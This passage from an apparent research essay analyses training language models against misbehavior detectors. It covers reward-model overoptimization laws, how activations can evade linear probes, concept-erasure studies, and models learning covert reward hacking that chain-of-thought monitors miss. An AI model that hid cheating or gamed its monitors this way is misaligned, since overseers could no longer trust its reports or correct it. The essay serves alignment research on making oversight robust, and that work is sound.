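The post also finds the adversarial category too broad and suggests dividing it by how an incentive goes wrong. The outcome that the incentive rewards most may be one nobody wanted, or that outcome may be fine but small steps toward it may lead somewhere bad. As an example of the second case, the post describes an agent that was supposed to learn to cross a room but learned to leave immediately, because ending the attempt with nothing was better than risking more penalties. Training against a detector could fail in the same way even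 if honest work would eventually earn the most reward, because a slightly better-hidden cheat may be easier to reach from the starting policy.

### How the damage grows with pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a proxy diverges from its goal under optimization. Their proxies were reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained and tested smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

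They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When a developer samples n answers and keeps the best, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d) for the best of n answers

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

with separate constants a and b for each method. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly it bends back down. In the best-of-n formula the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

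Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak gold score at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a stronger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so the divergence can't be used to compare pressure between methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

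In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. interpret the part of the gap between proxy and gold scores linked to the coefficient a as regressional, and the later decline, governed by the coefficient b, as mostly extremal. They did not expect to capture adversarial effects because their GPT-3-family models weren't capable enough. They warned that their fitted curves might break down for models capable of producing such effects.

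Their formula also gives an estimate of how much refitting helps. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. If repeated refitting teaches a model to be unreadable by any probe, as some worry, that assumption would fail for detectors because b would grow with every round.

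Later work has supported the general shape of the curves more than their exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

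Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the initial rise and add a limit that depends on the amount of data. In their model the true gain can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)} )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and q the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The possible gain grows with √K until K reaches roughly log(qM), and further optimization then brings only risk. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With q = 1, going from 500 comparisons to 50,000 raises it by 29%.

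They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly with √log M, which explained between 95% and 99% of its variation, although log M without the square root fit almost as well and sometimes slightly better. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

None of these experiments used a misbehavior detector. The theory of Aouad and colleagues treats the values of different answers as independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about another, but a probe is useful only because it generalizes. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to probes, though a detector fitted to a few hundred examples can plausibly withstand only limited optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized their policies for the proxy's score alone. Adding a task reward that favors cheating would probably make the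 decline start earlier.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy close to the answers on which the proxy is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

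Suppose that errors larger than t have a probability of 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of errors above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This would add at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, adding 10 points to their average would require a divergence of at least 50. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is not, for any level of proxy reward there is a policy that reaches it with almost no divergence from the original model and almost no improvement in what the developer wanted. The proof does not show that training will find such policies.

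Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true goal rise without limit if the error and the goal are light-tailed, independent and added together, and the goal has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search found an input that one model scored about 1.9 points above the average for ordinary answers, but a policy that produced this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13.

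Light tails and independence together should prevent the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves, so the decline still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails, and they give a small example of how much that can matter. The goal V is normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy has errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every value of V, but its highest values come almost entirely from large errors on cases in that range. As a result, V averages no more than about 1 however high the proxy goes.

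The catastrophic result requires heavy-tailed rewards, so it doesn't apply when the penalty uses a probe's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The most a policy can gain by fooling the probe is λ, the weight of the penalty. But if cheating raises the task reward by more than λ, it still gives a higher total reward than honest work, even if the detector flags it every time. A developer could remove the limit by penalizing the probe's raw weighted sum, but would then have to check how that sum behaves at extreme values. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because a detector's errors depend on how the model misbehaves and honesty can't increase without limit.

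### When higher stakes reveal skill at gaming

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how a signal loses its value when people respond to its use. People in the model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

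*Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a companion paper by the same economists, uses a version simple enough to calculate. A person's observed score is

x = η + m·c·γ

where η is the natural action, γ the gaming ability, m how easy the score is to manipulate, and c how strongly the decision depends on the score. Suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated with variances of 1, and that m = 1. At c = 0.5, natural action accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. At c = 1 it accounts for half, and at c = 2 for only 20%.

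Someone who ignored gaming would set c = 1, since scores match natural actions perfectly when nothing depends on them. In this example, the average squared error is then 1, the same as if they disregarded the scores and treated everyone as average. If the decision maker keeps adjusting c to fit the latest data, c settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best value is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than seems right once the data are in.

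For a detector, c corresponds to the penalty weight λ, η to the score an answer would get if nothing depended on the score, and γ to how easily training can lower that score without improving the behavior. The model gives a reason to keep λ moderate. It also implies that the detector loses information because γ varies. If γ were the same for every answer, all scores would shift by the same amount and no information would be lost.

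Several of the model's assumptions don't hold when an AI is trained against a detector. People in the model know the rule and respond to it in proportion to c, whereas a policy changes through training and its best response follows an exponential formula. The model's decision maker cares only about estimating η accurately, while a developer wants to reduce cheating and may accept a less informative detector to do so.

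The result can reverse if gaming ability is itself useful. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits with richer students preparing for it, but the entrance exam scores better predicted how students did in college. Preparing for a test may build knowledge that is useful later. It's hard to see a similar benefit in a model's ability to cheat without being flagged.

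## How much of a model's internal representation a probe covers

A linear probe turns thousands of activations into one number, so very different activations can get the same score. The Goodhart account is therefore right that misbehavior could go undetected in many ways, but this doesn't mean a model can easily evade the probe. Misbehavior depends on information inside the model, and if training moves that information to where the probe can't detect it, the rest of the network must still be able to use it.

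### One direction among thousands

A model's activations at one layer form an arrow h in a space with one dimension for each activation. In LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, this space has 4,096 dimensions. The probe's weights form a second arrow w in the same space. Before the squashing function, the score is w·h + b, so a change δ in the activations changes the score by w·δ, which is zero whenever δ is at right angles to w. In LLaMA 7B, there are 4,095 such directions that are also mutually perpendicular, and the activations can move any distance along them without affecting the score.

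The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in n dimensions, it is typically about ±1/√n, which is ±1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. So if a training update moves the activations in a random direction, the score changes by only about 1/64 as much as it would for an equally long move along w.

One can also delete everything the probe reads. The formula

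h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) · w

subtracts the part of h that lies along w. Then w·h′ is zero for every input, and the probe gives all inputs the same score. If activations vary equally in every direction, this removes 1/4,096 of their variance, or about 0.02%.

Lowering a score takes a similarly small change. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the average dishonest answer lies 2 units further along w than the average honest one. A typical activation is √4,096 = 64 units from the overall average. Moving the dishonest answers 2 units back along w, about 3% of that distance, would lower their average score to that of the honest answers.

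### Real activations vary unevenly

In real models, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many activations rise and fall together. If 100 directions carried nearly all the variance in equal shares, two random activation vectors would typically have a cosine of 1/10, and deleting one of those directions would remove 1% of the variance. Most changes along the other 3,996 directions would still not affect the probe's score. But the model would hardly use those directions in normal operation, so later layers might not respond to them usefully. Counting 4,095 directions that don't affect the score therefore overstates how many the model could use effectively to evade the probe.

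Uneven variance also makes the direction that a good probe reads differ from the direction in which honest and dishonest answers differ on average. Suppose a model has only two activations, and dishonest answers average 3 units higher than honest ones on both. Within each group, the first activation has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 3. The best linear probe gives the first activation nine times as much weight because it is less noisy. If the activations are normal and independent within each group, the probe's AUROC is 0.99.

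Deleting the probe's direction leaves a difference of 2.65 units between the two averages, mostly along the noisy activation. A new probe fitted to what remains has an AUROC of about 0.74. If both activations had been equally noisy, the probe would have pointed straight from one average to the other, and a new linear probe would have found nothing. This is one reason a new probe can work when the old one has failed. Differentiating through a probe pushes activations along the probe's direction, which may leave much of the difference between honest and dishonest answers in place.

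### Whether the network can still use the information

Later layers take weighted sums of the activations, just as a probe does. Suppose a component needed for the misbehavior computes u·h, where u is its list of weights and h is the activations. If training moves the relevant information to a direction at right angles to u, the component no longer receives it. The misbehavior can then continue only if training also adjusts u and the weights of every other component that needs the information. The information can't simply disappear either, because a model's output can't carry more information about something than its internal states do (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023, *LEACE*).

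Training can avoid these adjustments if there is a change that lowers the probe's score and leaves u·h as it was. Let w and u both have length 1, and let ρ be the cosine between them. The shortest change that lowers the score by c without affecting the component has length

c / √(1 − ρ²)

With a cosine of 0.25, this change is only 3% longer than the shortest change that lowers the score at all. It is 2.3 times as long with a cosine of 0.9 and 7 times as long with 0.99. If the probe and the component read exactly the same direction, no such change exists. With many components, ρ is the cosine between w and the closest direction that a combination of their weights can form.

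The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. A probe that reads one direction out of 4,096 could be very hard to get around if misbehavior depends on that direction, and a probe that reads a thousand directions could be easy to get around if misbehavior depends on none of them. (Whether developers can build detectors that read what misbehavior needs is a separate question.)

Belrose and colleagues provide good evidence that the number of dimensions a probe covers is a poor measure of how much those dimensions matter to the model. Their method, LEACE, edits a model's activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them better than a constant guess would, while changing the activations as little as possible. They used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. This removed fewer than 20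 dimensions per layer, because there were fewer than 20 parts of speech. It raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

In Pythia 12B, another open model, erasing part-of-speech information raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, while deleting the same number of dimensions at random raised it only to 0.63. After the part-of-speech erasure, the model did worse than a rule that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency, which has an error of 2.66.

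Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with an older method that doesn't correct for correlations between activations. The older method erased the same concept but raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, an increase more than twice as large as LEACE's. They attribute the difference to damage to other useful features. Uneven activations therefore affect both how much variance a direction carries and how much changing that direction damages other features.

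Erasing a concept can also have little effect on performance. When gender was removed from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, the accuracy of predicting each person's profession from what remained fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Predicting a profession mostly doesn't require information about gender, whereas predicting the next word does require information about parts of speech. Information about misbehavior could be of either kind. A deceptive answer may depend on a representation of the truth that the model also needs for many other tasks, while a probe may detect only a by-product that the model's later computations don't use.

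A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much the model depends on the information the probe detects. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance most at layer 11, but previous research had found that part-of-speech probes work best at earlier layers. A developer who chooses the layer with the highest AUROC may therefore choose one where the model depends little on that information.

These experiments applied LEACE to models that had already been trained, so the later layers could not adapt to the edits. Those layers could adapt during training, so the measured damage is closer to the immediate effect of a sudden change than to the effect after long training. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such edits would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form.

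### How many directions hold a concept

Fairness researchers have tried for years to remove attributes such as gender from representations, and their results indicate how widely a concept can spread through a representation. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict an attribute, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process on what remained. They applied this method to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women, along with neutral words.

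Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate male from female words, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process. The first classifier separated the words perfectly, but after 35 rounds accuracy was 49.3%. Deleting 10 directions found this way reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting 10 that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

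Later work suggests that count was a product of the method. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers do no better than constant guessing if and only if every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average, so if the averages are the same, the classifier has no consistent difference to use. With two groups, making the averages equal requires removing at most one suitably chosen direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one targeted deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older procedure.

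The example with two activations explains how both results can be right. Each round of *Null It Out* deletes the direction the classifier uses. When variance is uneven, some of the difference between the averages can remain, so another round finds more to delete. A method that deletes the difference itself needs only one step. For the 18 parts of speech in BERT, linear classifiers still had some accuracy after 20 rounds of *Null It Out* had deleted 360 dimensions, whereas LEACE removed all the linear information by deleting 17.

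A representation can contain information that linear classifiers no longer detect. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still identified the gender of words with 85.0% accuracy. But a different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so a developer can't assume that every detector more flexible than a linear probe will recover a signal the probe has lost.

Even the theorem's guarantee against linear classifiers covers only their expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when honest and dishonest answers have the same average. For example, suppose a linear score is 1 for 90% of honest answers and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of dishonest answers and 9 for the rest. Both groups average zero, yet a random honest answer outscores a random dishonest one 81% of the time.

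### When a detector at chance leaves information behind

Deleting directions from finished representations is a poor model of training, in which the network changes in response to a detector. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested a setup closer to training. A small network learned to turn a tweet into a list of numbers and to predict from them whether the tweet's sentiment was positive or negative. A second network, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race from the same numbers, while the first was also trained to make the adversary fail. The race labels were guesses based on the author's location and choice of words. Half the tweets had each label, so chance accuracy was 50%.

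After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that no information about race remained. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a fresh classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had been trained on. When the first network had been trained without an adversary, a fresh classifier reached 64.5%. Adversarial training had therefore removed more than half of the fresh classifier's accuracy above chance, although the adversary's own accuracy suggested it had removed all of it.

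Adversarial training removed less information about other attributes. In a network trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, it lowered a fresh classifier's accuracy at guessing gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%, and age from 59.4% to 57.3%. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the first network had not merely memorized how to fool the adversary on the training tweets, because fresh classifiers recovered the attributes from those tweets too.

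Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the fresh classifier's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. Raising the weight of the adversary's penalty to five times its default also stopped the network from learning sentiment.

Race was of little use for predicting sentiment in these data, so the network may not have used the information about race that remained. Elazar and Goldberg also trained on a version of the data in which race and sentiment were correlated. After adversarial training, a fresh classifier predicted race with 60.6% accuracy in that version, compared with 56.0% in the balanced one. This fits the idea that useful information is harder to remove, although the correlated version also had more information about race to begin with.

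Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in other kinds of data. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, they tried to remove demographic attributes from models trained on five tabular datasets and on chest X-rays. They tested the results with five fresh probes: a linear one, a decision-tree method and three small neural networks. None of the removal methods eliminated all the demographic information. In the X-ray models, the best fresh probe's AUROC for the demographic attribute fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, while the models' AUROC for diagnosing disease fell by only about 0.01.

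On the tabular data, removal went further but cost more. With the attribute strongly related to the outcome, fresh probes fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, and the AUROC on the main task fell by between 0.07 and 0.19. Some of this cost is unavoidable. If two groups have outcome rates π₀ and π₁, any predictor that gives both groups the same distribution of predictions has error rates e₀ and e₁ that satisfy

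e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

When Parikh and colleagues removed only the differences between groups within each outcome, which the main task didn't need, the task's AUROC usually fell by no more than 0.03.

Elazar and Goldberg's result suggests that a misbehavior detector used in training can fall to chance accuracy while the information it looked for remains in the model. This supports holding out a detector or training a fresh one afterward. But developers can't infer from it how well such a detector will work on a modern language model, because the network in the study was tiny by today's standards and the fresh classifier beat chance by only six points.

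### Training a language model against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz tested this directly on a version of the language model Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They gave it toxic comments from online discussions and asked for replies. A text classifier labeled each reply as toxic or not, and they trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's average activations at layer 20. Ten probes fitted to separate samples made similar predictions, but the average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25.

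Every pair of probes had a cosine between roughly 0.17 and 0.33, which is low for detectors of the same thing but far above the 0.03 typical of random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Since the cosines were similar across pairs, each probe may consist of a shared direction plus noise from its own small sample. If so, pushing activations along one probe's direction would change another probe's raw score about a quarter as much, and the held-out probes would degrade only slightly.

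Wehner and Fritz then trained the model in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a frozen probe's score added to the loss. In the second, they used direct preference optimization, which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and either the probes or the text classifier picked the least toxic reply as the chosen answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. After training, they tested the original probes, two held-out probes and two new probes fitted to the trained model.

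| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | not used in training | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
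| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the imitation runs, the penalty did little damage to the probes but also did little to reduce toxicity. The model learned the toxic comments almost equally well with and without it, and increasing its weight a thousandfold made no consistent difference. In these tests, which combined ten probes in three ways, 32% to 42% of replies were toxic, compared with 40% without a penalty.

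Toxicity was 23% before training, and the preference runs reduced it much more. Surprisingly, the probes stayed more accurate when probes had picked the answers than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell chosen from rejected answers encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read. That explanation seems doubtful, because preference training uses only the two texts and which one to prefer. The probes scored replies from the original model, so the model in training couldn't lower a score by changing its activations. The preference runs therefore test how well probes select training data, and only the imitation runs put pressure on the activations.

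The evidence is limited in any case, because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on just 100 prompts. The difference between 11% and 14% is therefore three replies. Toxicity is also easier to detect than deception because it is visible in the text. The results show at most that training against a frozen linear probe doesn't always ruin the probe, and that a new probe can make up for a small loss in detection.

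### Frozen or refitted probes

If a new probe works after training, a developer might also refit the probe during training to keep the penalty up to date as the model changes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is wary of this. He accepts that refitting the probe every 100 steps, say, would probably make the penalty more effective, but he suspects that repeated refitting makes a model hard to probe at all. After training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably still fit a new one.

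A commenter replied that if training has moved the information but a new linear probe can still read it, further training will probably move it to another linear direction rather than make it unreadable. Refitting the probe and continuing to train would then be roughly as risky as the first round. The commenter also suspects that a constantly updated probe could work better, because it would keep supplying a useful gradient and make moving the information less worthwhile.

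Nanda answered that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on the model to make the information unreadable to probes, and that this will eventually happen. Nanda can be right about the whole run even if the commenter is right about a single round. For example, if each round had an independent 2% chance of making the information unreadable, fifty rounds (5,000 steps with one refit every 100 steps) would have a 64% chance of doing so at some point.

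Frozen and refitted probes also differ in how their pressure on the model changes during training. The gradient through a probe, s(1 − s) · w, shrinks toward zero as the score s does, so a frozen probe has little effect on the activations once the model gets low scores. Refitting raises the scores of misbehavior again and restores the gradient. Moving the representation of misbehavior to another linear direction then lowers the score only temporarily, whereas a nonlinear representation would keep it low. Honest behavior would also keep it low, and the commenter hopes that training finds that first.

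The concept-removal experiments partly support each side. *Null It Out* removed all the linear information about gender from thousands of word vectors in 35 rounds, although the vectors had started out perfectly separable. Repeated rounds can therefore exhaust what linear probes read, but the researchers deleted the directions themselves, and no network had to keep working afterwards. In a 2026 toy experiment, a small network that needed a piece of information learned to keep using it in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect, even though the experimenter kept refitting the probe.

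Elazar and Goldberg's results are more encouraging for the commenter. Their adversary kept learning throughout training, yet a fresh classifier could still recover some of the information at the end. Resetting the adversary at intervals removed no more information than their other methods. However, their adversary was a small neural network, so the first network couldn't evade it just by encoding the information in a simple nonlinear form instead of a linear one, as it might with a linear probe.

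Another comment under the essay points out that a reward model is much like a linear probe on a language model's last layer, and that years of training against reward models don't seem to have harmed interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that takes the policy's text as input. Training against it puts direct pressure on that text and only indirect pressure on the policy's activations, so even a reward model that developers refit many times is little evidence about the effects of refitting a probe on the policy itself.

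## When concealment costs less than honest behavior

A detector that is easy to get around does little harm in training if honest behavior is easier still. The outcome depends on what each behavior costs. For a training process, the cost of a behavior has three parts:

- the reward it gives up compared with the best reward possible, after any penalty from the detector
- how rarely the current policy already produces it
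- how far the policy must move before the behavior becomes its usual one

Rarer behaviors often require a larger change to the model before they become habits, but two equally rare behaviors can require different amounts of change. Suppose a model leaves out any mention of a shortcut in one answer in a hundred, and solves a hard problem properly just as rarely. Making the omission a habit may take only a small change in style, whereas making correct solutions a habit takes skill the model doesn't have yet.

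Under a KL penalty, reward and rarity combine into one number. If the highest possible reward is 1, then

cost = (1 − net reward) + β · log(1/p₀)

where the net reward is the task reward minus the detector's penalty, β is the price of moving away from the reference model, and p₀ is the behavior's starting share. After training, each behavior's share is proportional to exp(−cost/β). This is the earlier formula for the best policy, written differently. The last term also covers distance as the KL divergence measures it, because a policy that switched entirely to a behavior with a starting share of p₀ would have a divergence of at least log(1/p₀). But it leaves out how much the model's weights must change.

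In the original example, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the costs are:

| | Honest work | Overt cheating | Covert cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward given up | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Price of rarity | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Total cost | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

Covert cheating was rare at first, and its much higher reward barely made up for that. This left it with an advantage of only 0.01 over honest work, so it ended up just slightly more common.

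### The example with easier tasks

Suppose honest work succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, and nothing else changes. Its cost falls from 0.57 to 0.17. After training with the penalty, 98% of answers are honest and nearly all the rest are covert cheating. Honest work and covert cheating cost the same when honest work succeeds about 51% of the time.

| Honest success rate | Honest work | Cheating | Cheating the detector misses | Catch rate |
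|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 89% | 79% | 11% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% | 47% | 11% |
| 70% | 87% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| 90% | 98% | 2% | 2% | 11% |

The detector catches 11% of cheating in every row because the success of honest work doesn't affect how the remaining cheating divides between overt and covert. Without the penalty, it would catch 88% in every row. The catch rate can therefore fall by the same amount whether the model cheats most of the time or hardly at all.

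At a success rate of 90%, the penalty helps. Without it, the trained model would cheat in 64% of answers, and the detector would miss cheating in 7.7% of all answers. With the penalty, the detector would miss cheating in only 1.8% of all answers, which is also lower than the 4.8% before any training. A developer could tell the good outcome from the bad one by checking flagged answers by hand, because about nine in ten flags would be false alarms at a success rate of 90%, compared with one in seven at 50%.

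The example suggests that concealment is most likely to outscore honesty on tasks that a model often fails when it works honestly. The faults people report in current models fit this pattern. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers today's models mostly well aligned, but it cites a list of exceptions by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes overselling incomplete work, playing down problems and cheating. In each case, a frank answer would probably have scored worse. A developer could narrow that gap by giving partial credit for an honest report of failure. With a credit of 0.4 per honest failure and a success rate of 50%, honest work would score 0.7 on average, the same as in the 70% row. However, a model given partial credit may learn to report failure without trying.

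### Rarity matters less as training goes on

The penalty for rarity is multiplied by β, but the reward given up is not, so lowering β favors rare behaviors with high rewards. In the original example, doubling β to 0.2 gives 81% honest work and 11% covert cheating, while halving it to 0.05 gives 1% honest work and 99% covert cheating. In a simple model of training without a KL penalty, training longer has the same effect as lowering β, because each round multiplies each behavior's share by another factor that depends only on its reward.

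Even the good result at a success rate of 90% depends on this limit, because covert cheating still earns a net reward of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for honest work. If β were below about 0.005, covert cheating would overtake honest work. If λ were above 1.25, honest work would earn more, and further training would favor it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a related worry from Steven Byrnes, who argues that if an AI system never stops learning, whatever objective drives its updates will gradually dilute any niceness that early training instilled. The essay replies that developers can continue alignment training alongside the other training, much as people's existing values shape how they learn from new experience. On Byrnes's argument, a model's honest habits will eventually erode if concealment keeps earning more reward than honesty. Continued alignment training could prevent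 this if it removes the difference in reward or keeps restoring those habits.

### Why training takes the nearby route

Reinforcement learning favors behavior close to the original model's, even when the developer adds no KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success. They compared it with copies that learned by imitating fixed examples. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. KL divergence from the original model explained 71% of the variation in this loss for language models and 96% for a small image network.

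The image network could answer with any digit of the same parity as the one it was shown, so many different policies could get a perfect score. Reinforcement learning ended up closer to the starting network than imitation did. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, this is because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers and only makes some of them more common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each step of imitation pulls the model toward a fixed target that may be far from what it currently produces.

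This research was about forgetting, and none of its tasks involved a detector, but the principle also applies to training against one. If several behaviors always earn full reward, then among policies that use only those behaviors, the one closest to the starting model keeps them in their original proportions. A model that starts with 60 honest answers for every covert cheat would keep that ratio if both always earned full reward.

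The preference for nearby behavior can also favor concealment over honesty. If a model already cheats openly, the nearest policy that satisfies the detector may be to keep cheating but hide the signs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that looked for reward hacks in its reasoning, such as making tests pass without writing the required function. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the reasoning. It could hide the cheating by changing the text of its reasoning, but to work honestly it had to solve the tasks.

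The timing of a penalty can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a developer first trains, without a penalty, the model from the original example, so that it cheats 99% of the time, then adds the penalty and uses this cheating model as the new reference. The formula now gives 98% covert cheating and less than 1% honest work, instead of 52% and 47%. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the best policy doesn't change, but training has to reach it from a model that answers honestly only 1% of the time. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly predicts that training on proxies will be safer when it starts with a mostly aligned model.

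Training can also miss a better option that takes practice. Suppose honest attempts currently succeed 20% of the time but would succeed 95% of the time after enough training. The net rewards, with λ = 1, are:

| Behavior | Task reward | Chance of a flag | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Honest work now | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Slightly hidden cheating | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
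| Well-hidden cheating | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Honest work after practice | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

If the model starts with 80% overt cheating, 10% slightly hidden cheating and 10% honest attempts, the slightly hidden cheating grows fastest, even though honest work would eventually get the highest reward. As this cheating spreads, it raises the average reward, and each update reinforces answers only if they score above that average. Once slightly hidden cheating makes up about a quarter of all answers, honest attempts score below average, so training makes them rarer before the model has become good at them.

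Honest attempts that succeed still receive above-average reward, so the model continues to learn from them. Whether it ends up honest depends on whether its skill improves faster than its honest attempts become less frequent. Training the model on easier tasks first might help, because honest work would then already succeed often when the penalty begins.

### A condition for encouraging real effort

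Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with people. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can get someone to improve instead of gaming the evaluation. In their model a person has a limited budget of effort to divide among several actions. The evaluator can't see the effort, only features that result from it, such as test scores. Each feature has the value

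Fᵢ = fᵢ( Σⱼ αⱼᵢ xⱼ )

where xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator chooses a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort to get the highest score.

The paper's main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework score only. For either score alone, dishonesty is more efficient than studying.

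But the teacher can still make studying the best strategy. To match one hour of study, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If returns are constant and both marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is at least as good as the alternatives as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 points, so the student would do better to cheat.

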